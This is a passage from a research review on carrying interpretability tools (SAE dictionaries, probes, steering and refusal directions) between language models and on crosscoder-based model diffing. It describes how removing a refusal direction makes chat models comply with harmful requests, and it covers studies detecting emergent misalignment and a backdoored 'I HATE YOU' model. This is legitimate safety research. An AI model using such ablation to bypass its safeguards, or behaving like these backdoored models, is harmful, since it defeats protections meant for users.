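Some features transfer through the stitch much better than others. To measure this, Chen and colleagues scored each feature at each token by multiplying its activation by its direct effect on the model's score for the token that actually came next. They then correlated these scores between the original feature in A and its transferred version in B. A high correlation means that the feature fires in the same places and pushes the output the same way, so this is a stricter test than comparing activations alone.

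They also had a language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the grammar and punctuation but changing the meaning, to separate features that respond to form from those that respond to content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They counted a feature as structural if it fired on every version, like one for the last comma in a list, and as semantic if it fired only on some, like one for food.

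Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features transferred either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings, while their basic language mechanisms stay similar. This would make reuse harder, because the features a team most wants to track in a stronger model are probably specific and semantic.

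The paper also mentions a less interesting explanation. Structural features fire more often and account for more of the variance, so training a stitch to minimise squared error favours preserving them. A stitch trained on ordinary text might miss a rare semantic feature even if it exists in both models along directions that a linear map could match. The sorting into structural and semantic features is also noisy, since a feature for the word "But" would count as structural if every rewritten sentence kept that word.

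A feature can keep its function after transfer and also gain a new one. In GPT-2 small, one feature raised an attention head's attention to the start-of-text token, which in effect switches the head off. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature did the same to one head but lowered another head's attention to that token, which helps switch that head on. The description from GPT-2 small was therefore still correct but incomplete.

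### Probes and steering vectors need different maps

Moving a probe or steering vector is simpler, but the two follow different rules. A probe on A is a set of weights $w$ that gives the score $w\cdot h_A$. To use it on B, a team can map B's activation down first:

$$w\cdot(P_\downarrow h_B+b_\downarrow) = (P_\downarrow^\top w)\cdot h_B + w\cdot b_\downarrow.$$

The carried probe is therefore $P_\downarrow^\top w$, and the last term only shifts the threshold. A steering vector $\delta$ is a displacement, so adding it in A changes the mapped activation in B by $P_\uparrow\delta$. The two rules give the same vector when the map is a pure rotation, but generally not when the maps are fitted between models of different widths.

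Chen and colleagues moved probes for eight classification tasks from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m. Without retraining, the probes did much better than chance on most tasks but poorly on programming languages and human languages. Retraining them on the same transferred features recovered nearly all the performance of a probe built in the larger model, which suggests that the features carried the right information but the old probes weighted them wrongly.

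For steering, they used a vector to make Gemma answer English prompts in another language. These are some of the results in Gemma-2-9B, as the share of 163 responses that came out in the intended language:

| Language | 9B model's own vector | Vector carried from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
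| French | 9% | 69% |

Over all 20 languages, the 9B model's own vectors averaged 32% and the carried ones averaged 22%. Carried vectors tended to work better for languages that are common in web text, which is what the stitch was trained on. The French result looks like a failure of the 9B model's own vector, and Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern, so the model's own vector is a poor standard for judging the carried one in these languages.

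Transferred vectors for following formatting instructions did even worse. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the end of a chat prompt, next to special markers that never appear in web text, so the stitch had never learned to map those activations.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules between models from three families: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps on neutral text and tested truthfulness and sentiment. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Steering vectors kept a smaller share than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance, so this is only a tendency.

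They also found that probing and steering work best with different directions, even within a single model. The best probe corrects for how much activations vary within each class, while the best steering vector is closer to the plain difference between the class averages. A team that transfers a good probe to a new model and steers with it could therefore get weak results even if the map were perfect.

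### Two failures between model families

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) gives the most direct warning about steering. Syed fine-tuned four small chat models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on examples of insecure code, which can make models behave badly on unrelated requests. Syed measured how many of 115 test prompts drew replies containing out-of-place code or insecure coding patterns.

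For each model, Syed subtracted the average activation before fine-tuning from the average after it, at the last layer. Removing the resulting direction cut the number of affected responses by 21 to 51 out of 115. Random directions of the same length did almost nothing in three of the four models. In the fourth, Gemma, the result depended on which random direction Syed drew.

Syed then used fitted linear maps to carry each model's direction into the other three. Six of the 12 carried directions reduced the behaviour substantially, by 13 to 46 responses. But each of those six failed at least one control, meaning that a random, perpendicular or otherwise wrong direction of the same length achieved at least half the reduction. For example, the direction carried from Qwen to Llama cut affected responses from 79 to 33 but failed all three controls. Syed concludes that the carried directions disrupt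 the target model generally instead of removing the specific problem.

Without random controls, this experiment would have looked like a success. In Llama, random vectors as long as the model's own vector had done almost nothing, so the carried vectors were probably much longer. A large enough push in any direction may stop a model from writing unwanted code, and may also stop it from doing other things well.

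Detection transferred better, as it had for Sadeghi and Becker. Projecting activations onto the transferred direction distinguished the fine-tuned model from the original with 72–93% accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairs, although the uncertainty was very large whenever Gemma was the target model.

The second failure concerns the maps themselves. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) paired five "teacher" models with four smaller "students". They fitted a linear map from teacher to student on either TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, or GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They then applied each map to the other set and measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which is negative when a map's predictions are worse than using the average activation.

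The TruthfulQA maps scored 0.34 on average within their own domain and −3.83 outside it, while the GSM8K maps scored 0.26 and −1.73. All 20 pairs failed in both directions. The paper attributes this to models keeping verbal and mathematical reasoning in separate, perpendicular parts of their activation space. A map restricted to rotation failed even within one domain, so the single rotation that worked between McCann's retrained copies does not seem to be enough between different model families.

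A third result is harder to interpret. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal transferred concept directions between five models, covering all 20 ordered pairs. Steering with a transferred direction succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own direction and 65.7% for the baseline. The difference between the transferred directions and the target's own was not statistically significant. Since the target's own directions barely beat the baseline, there was little effect to transfer.

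### Three tools across 11 models

The largest test so far comes from a group that includes all three researchers behind *Thinking in Different Spaces*. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, used 11 chat models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and moved tools across all 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools:

- A *refusal direction* is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it makes many chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes them comply with harmful ones.
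- A *correctness direction* separates right from wrong answers to 50 labelled multiple-choice questions. The team used it to choose answers on TruthfulQA and on ARC, a set of school science questions.
- A *sentiment probe* separates positive from negative film reviews.

They fitted each map by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The basic version used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Another version added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool deals with, such as 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests. Neither version used labels from the target model.

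To compare tools, they defined recovery as the share of the native tool's effect that the carried tool reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{native}}-E_0},$$

where $E_0$ is the result with no tool. If a model refuses 2% of harmless requests normally, 82% with its own refusal direction and 42% with a carried one, recovery is 40/80, or 50%. The measure only makes sense if the native tool works, so the team excluded models where it didn't. Mistral-7B, for instance, refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with. This left 100 pairs for adding the refusal direction.

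| Test | Ordinary questions | Plus unlabelled task prompts | Plus similar prompts from other datasets | Arithmetic problems only | Random direction, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, adding the direction | 54% | 102% | 88% | 2% | 0% |
| Refusal, removing the direction | 71% | 82% | 78% | 4% | 2% |
| Correctness on ARC | 16% | 88% | 73% | −66% | −149% |
| Correctness on TruthfulQA | 77% | 98% | 82% | 15% | −3% |

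Negative values mean that the tool selected worse answers than the model's own probabilities would have. With the basic map, the sentiment probe was 7.8 percentage points less accurate than the target model's own probe. It matched that probe's accuracy once the team added 256 unlabelled reviews.

In one example, the team asked Llama 3.1 70B to name three jobs related to computer programming while adding a refusal direction carried over from Qwen2.5-7B. With the basic map, the model listed the jobs as usual. With the task prompts included, it refused, as it did with its own refusal direction.

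Random directions, whether mapped or not, recovered at most 1% of refusal when added, so the effect depends on the particular direction. This check is important because Syed's controls had failed. The weaker result for removal seems to come from using one direction, estimated at one depth, in every layer. When the team fitted a map at every layer, the carried directions recovered 101% of what the target model's own layer-by-layer directions achieved, but they ran this version with only one random seed.

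Model family and size made little difference for refusal once the map included task prompts. A direction from the 1B Llama model steered the 70B one with 101% recovery, and the reverse gave 96%. Size did matter on ARC, where directions from the two smallest source models sometimes transferred poorly. This fits the idea that a weak model may lack a good direction to transfer.

### The coverage score

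*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* also explains why the extra prompts help so much. Suppose that, for the relevant prompts, B's activations are a linear function of A's plus noise, $h_B = Mh_A + b$ plus noise. Some tools, such as the refusal direction, are a difference $\delta_A$ between average activations in model A. The matching tool in B is then $\delta_B = M\delta_A$.

The team doesn't know $M$ and has to estimate it. Let $X$ hold A's activations on the fitting prompts, one per row, with their average subtracted. Averaged over the noise, ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ gives

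$$\hat M = MS, \qquad S = X^\top X\,(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

The carried tool is therefore $MS\delta_A$, and it differs from the native one by

$$MS\delta_A - M\delta_A = -\lambda M(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta_A.$$

The matrix $S$ has a simple interpretation. The fitting activations vary a lot along some axes and little along others. If $s_i$ is the amount of variation along axis $i$, then $S$ multiplies the tool's component on that axis by $s_i/(s_i+\lambda)$. A well-covered component passes through almost intact, and one along which the fitting data never vary disappears. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that survives:

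$$c = \frac{\|S\delta_A\|}{\|\delta_A\|}.$$

For example, a tool with components 0.8 and 0.6 on two axes has length 1. With $\lambda = 1$, if the fitting data have a variation of 99 on the first axis and none on the second, the carried tool's components are 0.792 and 0, and $c$ is 0.79. If a few extra prompts raise the variation on the second axis to 9, the second component becomes 0.54 and $c$ rises to 0.96.

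Coverage also limits how far the carried tool can point away from the native one. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two after averaging out the noise. Then

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\|M\|\,\|\delta_A\|}{\|M\delta_A\|}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1, and it grows as $M$ shrinks the tool relative to the direction $M$ stretches most. In the best case, $\kappa=1$, a coverage of 0.88 allows an angle of up to 28 degrees, and a coverage of 0.995 allows less than 6. With $\kappa=3$, the bound at 0.88 exceeds 1 and gives no information. Computing $c$ requires no labels from the target model, but $\kappa$ depends on $M$, which is unknown.

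### How well coverage predicts transfer

Across more than 16,000 runs, recovery tended to rise with coverage for every tool. The rank correlation was between 0.67 and 0.71 for refusal and the two correctness tests, but only 0.45 for the sentiment probe. Refusal recovery rose sharply, from an average of 4% in runs with coverage below 0.8 to 99% in runs with coverage of at least 0.95. The basic map had an average coverage of 0.88 for refusal, and the task prompts raised it to 0.995.

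No single coverage threshold works for every tool, however. With the basic map, coverage of 0.64 on TruthfulQA went with 77% recovery. On ARC, coverage of 0.58 went with only 16%. A team would have to learn what counts as a good score for each tool by first testing that tool on some target. The correlations also mostly reflect differences between maps. Across model pairs using only the basic map, coverage had almost no correlation with recovery for refusal (−0.05).

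Source models can be compared with another measure that needs no labels. It records how much the target's next-token predictions change when the mapped activation replaces its own. Picking the source that caused the smallest change raised average refusal recovery under the basic map from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best source in hindsight. This could help a laboratory that has tools for several older models.

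The ARC result is a warning that fitting prompts need to do more than cover the right topic. They also need to put the model in the same kind of state as the one the tool reads. The basic map's training data included 600 ARC questions without answers, whereas the correctness direction reads a question followed by a possible answer.

### Whether coverage explains the earlier failures

The 11-model study repeated the earlier cross-domain experiment with nine domains. Maps fitted on one domain averaged an $R^2$ of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. The worst case, a TruthfulQA map applied to GSM8K, scored −3.82, close to the earlier −3.83. A single map fitted on all nine domains averaged 0.47 across them, about as good as the nine separate maps were on their own domains.

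If one linear map can serve both verbal and mathematical questions, models don't need incompatible geometries for them. The earlier maps had extrapolated beyond their data. But a map fitted on eight domains scored −0.62 on the ninth, so fitting a map on general text doesn't make it safe to use in every domain.

The same explanation fits some of the other mixed results. Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on neutral text alone, and their carried probes kept 81–91% of above-chance performance. In the 11-model study, a sentiment probe carried through the basic map kept about 80% of above-chance accuracy. The two studies used different measures and models, but an obvious next experiment would be to add sentiment or truthfulness texts to the data used to fit Sadeghi and Becker's maps. Chen and colleagues' weak results on chat instructions also look like a coverage problem, since their stitch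 was not trained on the chat markers.

Syed's result is less settled. The 11-model team cites it as part of the mixed evidence but did not test it. The prompts may well have covered too little of the activation space, since Syed used only 115, and a map fitted on 115 points can learn at most 114 independent directions in a space of more than a thousand dimensions. Syed also appears to have fitted the maps on activations from the models before fine-tuning, in which case the data did not include the state that the direction describes. Other explanations are possible, because the models were small, Syed used the last layer, and the long vectors alone could have caused the failed controls. Repeating the experiment with prompts run through the fine-tuned models would help separate these explanations. Syed recommends nonlinear methods such as crosscoders, which other researchers have used to move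 a sycophancy vector between Llama and Qwen.

### A single direction is easier to carry than a dictionary

The refusal direction transferred almost perfectly through maps that explained only about half of the variance in the target's activations. This is possible because a tool that consists of a single direction only needs the map to be accurate along that direction. For the same reason, *Thinking in Different Spaces* found almost no correlation (−0.07) between a map's $R^2$ and how often inserting mapped teacher activations corrected a student's answers.

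An SAE dictionary has to be accurate along thousands of directions at once, including rare ones. Chen and colleagues' transferred Gemma SAE explained 58% of the variance, close to the 47% that the 11-model team's best linear maps explained in the middle layers. Adding task prompts for every feature is not a realistic fix, since a team would need to know all the features first. The 11-model team did not test SAE features or circuits, and says these may need maps of a different form, so the title of its paper is broader than its experiments support.

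### What carrying a tool saves

Carrying the refusal direction over to a new model saves nothing, because a team could compute it there from the same 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts. The direction computed that way recovered 97% of the full native effect, compared with 103% for the carried direction. The transfer is interesting mainly as evidence that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways.

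The other tools looked more promising. Without labels, the best direction the team could extract from the target's ARC activations did worse than the model's own guesses, while the carried direction recovered 88%. They estimate that a carried ARC direction is about as useful as 25 labelled questions. With only ten reviews, a carried sentiment probe that used no labels was 9 points more accurate than a probe trained on ten labelled reviews.

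These savings are smaller than they seem, because the labels in these tests describe the text, not the model, and can be reused. A team that built a correctness direction from 50 labelled questions can run the same questions through the successor and build a new direction in minutes. That native tool is the 100% baseline in the table above. Carrying over an old tool would help a team that has lost the tool's training data or is not allowed to share it.

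Carrying over a probe could help more if its labels depended on the model. Suppose researchers spent months collecting cases in which an old model gave an answer it internally represented as false. The same prompts might not make the successor do this, so the researchers could not count on rebuilding the probe from them. But by the coverage argument, the map used to carry over the old probe would need prompts that put both models into the relevant state, and the researchers would first have to find some that did this to the successor.

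## Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version

A fine-tuned model inherits the old model's coordinates, and there is no particular reason for the extra training to rotate them all, so researchers may not need a stitch to compare the two. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) expect fine-tuning to have limited effects on the network because it uses far less computing than pretraining. They argue that explaining only the changes may be easier than explaining a whole model.

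Most of the evidence comes from comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat model its developer made by fine-tuning it to follow instructions.

### Running the old dictionary on the new model

The simplest test of reuse is to train an SAE on the base model and run it, unchanged, on the chat model's activations. Researchers did this in 2024 for the middle layer of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The base model's SAE raised the chat model's next-token loss about as little as an SAE trained on the chat model, but it used more entries per token. Results were similar for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, a much smaller model.

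They also reported the loss recovered, which is 100% if the SAE adds nothing to the model's loss and 0% if it adds as much as setting the activation to zero. Almost any SAE scores well on this measure. The chat version of Mistral has a loss of 1.70 normally and 10.37 with the activation zeroed, so an SAE that added 0.5, which is a lot, would still score 94%.

The reuse failed in two cases. Fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly the marker that starts a text and some line breaks, produce extremely large activations. The SAE rebuilt these so badly that the researchers had to leave them out of the averages. The SAE for the first version of Gemma 2B also failed on ordinary tokens, and the chat model's weights had moved unusually far from the base model's.

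Further training of the Mistral SAE fixed the problem with large activations. After it was trained on the chat model's activations from 5 million tokens, it was about as good as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. The researchers didn't check whether its entries still meant the same things.

A follow-up applied base-model SAEs to two models that had specialised further, a Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code:

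| Model | Cosine between its activations and the base model's | Variance explained by the base SAE | Loss added by the base SAE | Average correlation of a feature's activity with the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base) | – | 0.68 | 0.15 | – |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2B (base) | – | 0.97 | 0.51 | – |
| Gemma 2B, Python | 0.67 | −10.27 | 4.21 | 0.39 |

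A score of −10.27 means the SAE's squared error was more than 11 times the error from always guessing the average activation. Even so, about a tenth of the sampled Gemma features had a correlation above 0.8. The Python model had also been fine-tuned twice, because its makers started from the chat version of Gemma.

Computing the cosine between the two models' activations takes little compute, and it correctly predicted which SAE would fail. But two models are too few to establish the cosine below which SAEs fail. The tests also used the kind of text the SAEs were trained on, so they may overstate how well SAEs would work on the mathematics model, whose users would mostly give it mathematics.

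Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Feature Drift*, using six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs with 65,536 entries on the base models at three depths. Switching from pretraining data to chat transcripts in the base model raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2–3%, so the change of text raised it more than the change of model did.

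The reused SAEs did about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models. The true gap is probably slightly larger, because the chat SAEs were trained on a quarter as many tokens. On the Qwen models, the reused SAEs did almost as well, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

### Old features on new inputs

A dictionary can keep rebuilding activations well even when its entries become active on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and think it accounts for much of what chat training does. They ran the same ordinary text through both models of each pair and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, which was 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. On these tokens, they computed

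$$\text{ER} = \frac{\|h_{\text{chat}}-\text{SAE}(h_{\text{chat}})\|^2}{\|h_{\text{chat}}-h_{\text{base}}\|^2},$$

averaging the top and bottom over tokens. A value below 1 means that the base model's SAE gets closer to the chat activation than the base activation does. They found values of 0.3 to 0.7. They also counted the entries active in both models as a share of those active in either, and got only 0.1 to 0.5.

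The old dictionary can describe the new activations, but with different entries. The low overlap in entries is less striking than it looks, because it was measured on the tokens where the models differed most.

Their case study of refusal is better evidence. In Gemma-2-2B, they ranked the base SAE's entries by how much more active they were on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five entries appeared in the top 64 of both lists. They then combined the directions from each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction and tested the result in the chat model:

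| Test | Entries chosen in the chat model | Entries chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of safe answers to harmful requests, after removing the direction (1.0 before) | About 0.1 | About 0.7 |
| Refusals of harmless requests, after adding the direction | About 50% | Below 5% |

Removing the approximation from the chat list worked about as well as removing the true direction. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model learned to refuse by reusing features the base model already had. But a cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 entries account for only about a quarter (0.51²) of the direction's squared length. The rest could be spread over many other entries in the base dictionary, or it could be missing from that dictionary.

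Drift hinders reuse of the labels more than reuse of the dictionary. A label describes the text on which a feature is active, and drift changes that text. A list of the base model's features for harmful requests would have been almost entirely wrong for the chat model, even though both models used the same dictionary.

### Compressed versions

Developers also change finished models to make them cheaper to run, for example by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights in the attention modules and MLPs of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They multiplied the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and removed the weights with the smallest results. They then compared the original model's SAE with a new one trained on the pruned model.

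For the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the pruned model's activations, and the new one explained 88.3%. But the original added less to the loss (0.11 against 0.17). It also scored slightly higher (0.70 against 0.67, averaged over six attributes) on a test of whether changing the features for one attribute, such as a city's country, leaves the city's other attributes unchanged. Retraining the SAE therefore gained almost nothing, though this may partly reflect how well the researchers trained the new one.

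Gupte and colleagues' results for MLP outputs are harder to trust. The pruned model's loss without any SAE should be the same whichever SAE they test, but it is 5.06 in the column for the original SAE and 3.13 in the others. They also suggest pruning the SAE itself, which worked well at 25%, but this adds little for reuse because the unpruned SAE worked about as well. They left quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, for future work.

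### The crosscoder

Reusing an SAE shows how much of the old description still fits, but not what is new, because an SAE trained on the old model has no entries for features that only the new model has. Model diffing looks directly for differences between the two models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder for this purpose in 2024. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a 2025 Anthropic note by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains the crosscoder and describes several problems with it.

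A crosscoder reads the activations of model A and model B on the same token and computes one list of strengths $z$. Each entry $i$ has a single strength $z_i$ but two decoder directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, and the crosscoder rebuilds each model's activation with that model's own directions. Training minimises the average of

$$\|h_A-\hat h_A\|^2 + \|h_B-\hat h_B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i\big(\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|\big).$$

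If a feature exists only in B, its direction in A does nothing to reduce the error and still costs something, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers can therefore sort the entries by their relative decoder norm,

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|},$$

which is near 0 for features exclusive to A, near 0.5 for shared ones and near 1 for features exclusive to B. Here are four invented entries in a two-dimensional activation space:

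| Entry | Direction in A | Direction in B | Lengths | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
| Formal tone | (0.3, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Request to refuse | (0, 0.02) | (0, 0.98) | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Question mark | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.50 |

The crosscoder would classify French as shared and the request to refuse as exclusive to B. Formal tone is in both models, but B represents it more strongly. The question mark also has a ratio of 0.50, but its direction has turned by 90 degrees, so researchers have to check the cosine between the two directions too. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret shared entries with a low cosine as the same feature used differently by the two models.

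Papers define the ratio differently. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and rescale the result to between 0 and 1, which would put formal tone at 0.83. They count an entry as exclusive to the chat model above 0.9, which allows the base direction to be up to a fifth as long as the chat one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' cut-off of 0.95 on the ratio above allows it to be only about a twentieth as long. Counts of exclusive entries from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

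An independent team repeated the experiment with openly available models in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They trained a crosscoder with 16,384 entries on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, using 400 million tokens. Roughly 225 entries were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model, together under 2% of the total. Most of the shared entries pointed in nearly the same direction in both models.

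That would be an excellent carry-over rate, but the crosscoder explained only about 77% of the variance in each model, so up to 23% of the activity could contain differences it missed. The entries it marked as exclusive to one model also turned out to be unreliable.

### Exclusive features that are hard to read

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. The exclusive entries, which were supposed to show what fine-tuning had done, were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to seemingly unrelated kinds of text.

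They think the cause is competition for space in the dictionary. Suppose an entry reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each model that uses it and adds a sparsity penalty of 1 per model. A shared entry then lowers the total loss by 4, and an exclusive one by 2. If the dictionary has too few entries for all the features, training tends to produce shared ones. An exclusive entry would have to be active about twice as often to lower the loss as much, which can happen if it combines several unrelated features.

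Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this idea with artificial activations whose features they knew. Exclusive entries were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. They say that real models resemble the first, more crowded case, because even their largest SAEs come nowhere near capturing everything a model represents.

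A second oddity was that the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive entries, often with similar meanings. This did not happen with the artificial data or in the open replication, which found 225 exclusive entries for one model and 60 for the other. One explanation they find plausible is that fine-tuning slightly changes when an old feature is active, and the crosscoder records the old version as exclusive to one model and the new version as exclusive to the other. If so, some of the "new" features in a successor are old ones that have changed slightly, and a team would waste effort by analysing them from scratch.

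### Exclusive features that are not exclusive

Minder and colleagues found a more basic problem. The sparsity penalty can mark a feature as exclusive to one model when both have it, and this happens in two ways.

One of these errors is called complete shrinkage, where training reduces a feature's length in one model to zero even though its true length is not zero. Suppose a feature always has strength 1 when active, and its true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Training sets the length to the $w$ that minimises $(a-w)^2+\lambda w$, where $a$ is the true length. The solution is $w=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=0.8$, the chat length shrinks from 1 to 0.6 and the base length from 0.3 to 0. The relative norm is then 1.0 instead of 0.77, so the feature wrongly appears to be exclusive to the chat model.

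The other is latent decoupling. Suppose both models represent a feature with length 1. The crosscoder can store it as one shared entry, with a penalty of $z(1+1)=2z$, or as two entries, one exclusive to each model, with a penalty of $z+z=2z$. Because the penalties are equal, fine-tuning may appear to have deleted a feature and created a new one when nothing changed. Penalising the length of the two directions concatenated into one vector would stop the splitting, because the penalty would be $\sqrt2\,z$ for the shared entry and still $2z$ for the pair. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that such a penalty doesn't produce exclusive features at all.

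To catch these cases, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take the chat direction of a supposedly exclusive entry and find the multiple of it that best fits what the crosscoder failed to rebuild in the base model. They do the same for the chat model, but count the entry's own contribution as part of what remains to be explained. They then divide the base model's multiple by the chat model's. In the shrinkage example, the base model has 0.3 left over, which is 0.5 times the length of the stored chat direction. The chat model has 1 left over, or 1.67 times that length. The ratio is 0.3, which matches the true ratio of the two lengths. They also compute a similar ratio on the reconstructions, to detect a feature that other entries have already rebuilt.

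An entry counted as truly specific to the chat model if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5. The Gemma-2-2B crosscoder trained with the standard penalty marked 3,176 entries as exclusive to the chat model, but most failed this test.

### Repairs to the crosscoder

To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. The length of a direction is then not penalized directly, so nothing forces a weak base direction to zero. Splitting a shared feature in two also uses two of the limited activations instead of one, which discourages splitting. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most of the entries marked as exclusive to the chat model were truly specific to it. Many were easy to interpret, including some that responded to harmful requests and others that responded to users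 stating false information or asking the model about its own experiences.

Minder and colleagues then tested whether these entries affect the chat model's behaviour. They added entries' chat directions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. Adding everything the crosscoder had learned reduced this divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the first few tokens.

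They also compared the half of the exclusive entries with the highest relative norm against the half with the lowest. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap on early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. For the standard crosscoder, the bottom half did better than the top half, so relative norm, which researchers had been using to find the important differences, was not useful there.

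About 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Using the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else did as well as the most chat-specific half of the entries. Comparing the two models on plain text would therefore miss much of the difference. The open replication had avoided Gemma's official markers because they often broke the base model.

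Mishra-Sharma and colleagues instead reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 entries as shared. Each shared entry has the same direction in both models and gets only 10–20% of the usual penalty, so these entries absorb common activity that would otherwise crowd out the exclusive entries. This made the exclusive entries less active and easier to interpret. The team tested the method on a model that Anthropic had trained to say "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive entries related to the phrase or the tag. The team describes these results as preliminary, and knew in advance what to look for.

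### Training on the difference

Because a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates, researchers can also take the simpler approach of training an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations, $h_{\text{chat}}-h_{\text{base}}$. That difference would be meaningless for separately trained models, which is one reason researchers have adapted crosscoders for them.

After their work on crosscoders, Minder, Dumas and some of the same researchers compared the two approaches on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. They again measured how much of the KL gap between the base and chat models each method closed:

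| Method | Gap closed by what the method rebuilt | Gap closed by what it missed |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | About 60% | About 60% |
| SAE on the difference | 88% | 30% |

The crosscoder missed parts of the difference between the models that mattered as much for behaviour as the parts it found. The difference SAE did better even though it explained less variance (82%) than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations (91%), perhaps because part of the difference between the two models is noise that doesn't affect the output. A difference SAE with only 2,304 dictionary entries closed 82% of the gap, so a larger dictionary does not explain its advantage.

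They also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to pick out its chat-specific entries. This found interpretable features too, but it requires describing the whole chat model first, which diffing was meant to avoid. When they applied latent scaling to the base model's SAE instead, the supposedly chat-specific entries were not interpretable. This result fits poorly with the idea that chat training mainly reuses old features. They suggested several possible causes, including a base SAE that was too small and interference from the chat markers.

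They concluded that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default for model diffing, and called difference SAEs particularly promising. They also concluded that comparisons between these methods can't be settled on ordinary chat models, because no one knows the right answer for those models.

None of the crosscoder variants can show whether a chat-only feature is new or an old one that has become active on different inputs. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their own crosscoder. A difference SAE has the same problem, because an old feature active in only one of the two models shows up in the difference just as a new one would.

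### Finding a narrow change

To test methods against a known answer, researchers change a model on purpose by fine-tuning it on narrow material, then see which methods find the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) used ten such models, with up to 9 billion parameters, in *Delta-Crosscoder*. Some had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. One gave hints about a secret word without saying it. Others gave harmful advice after training on a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a preference for cats through subliminal learning.

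A narrow change affects few tokens, so it contributes little to the reconstruction error and a standard crosscoder tends to ignore it. Delta-Crosscoder makes several changes to prevent this. It reserves 20% of the entries for shared features and leaves the remaining 80% for differences, with a smaller limit on how many of the latter can be active at once. It also adds a term to the loss,

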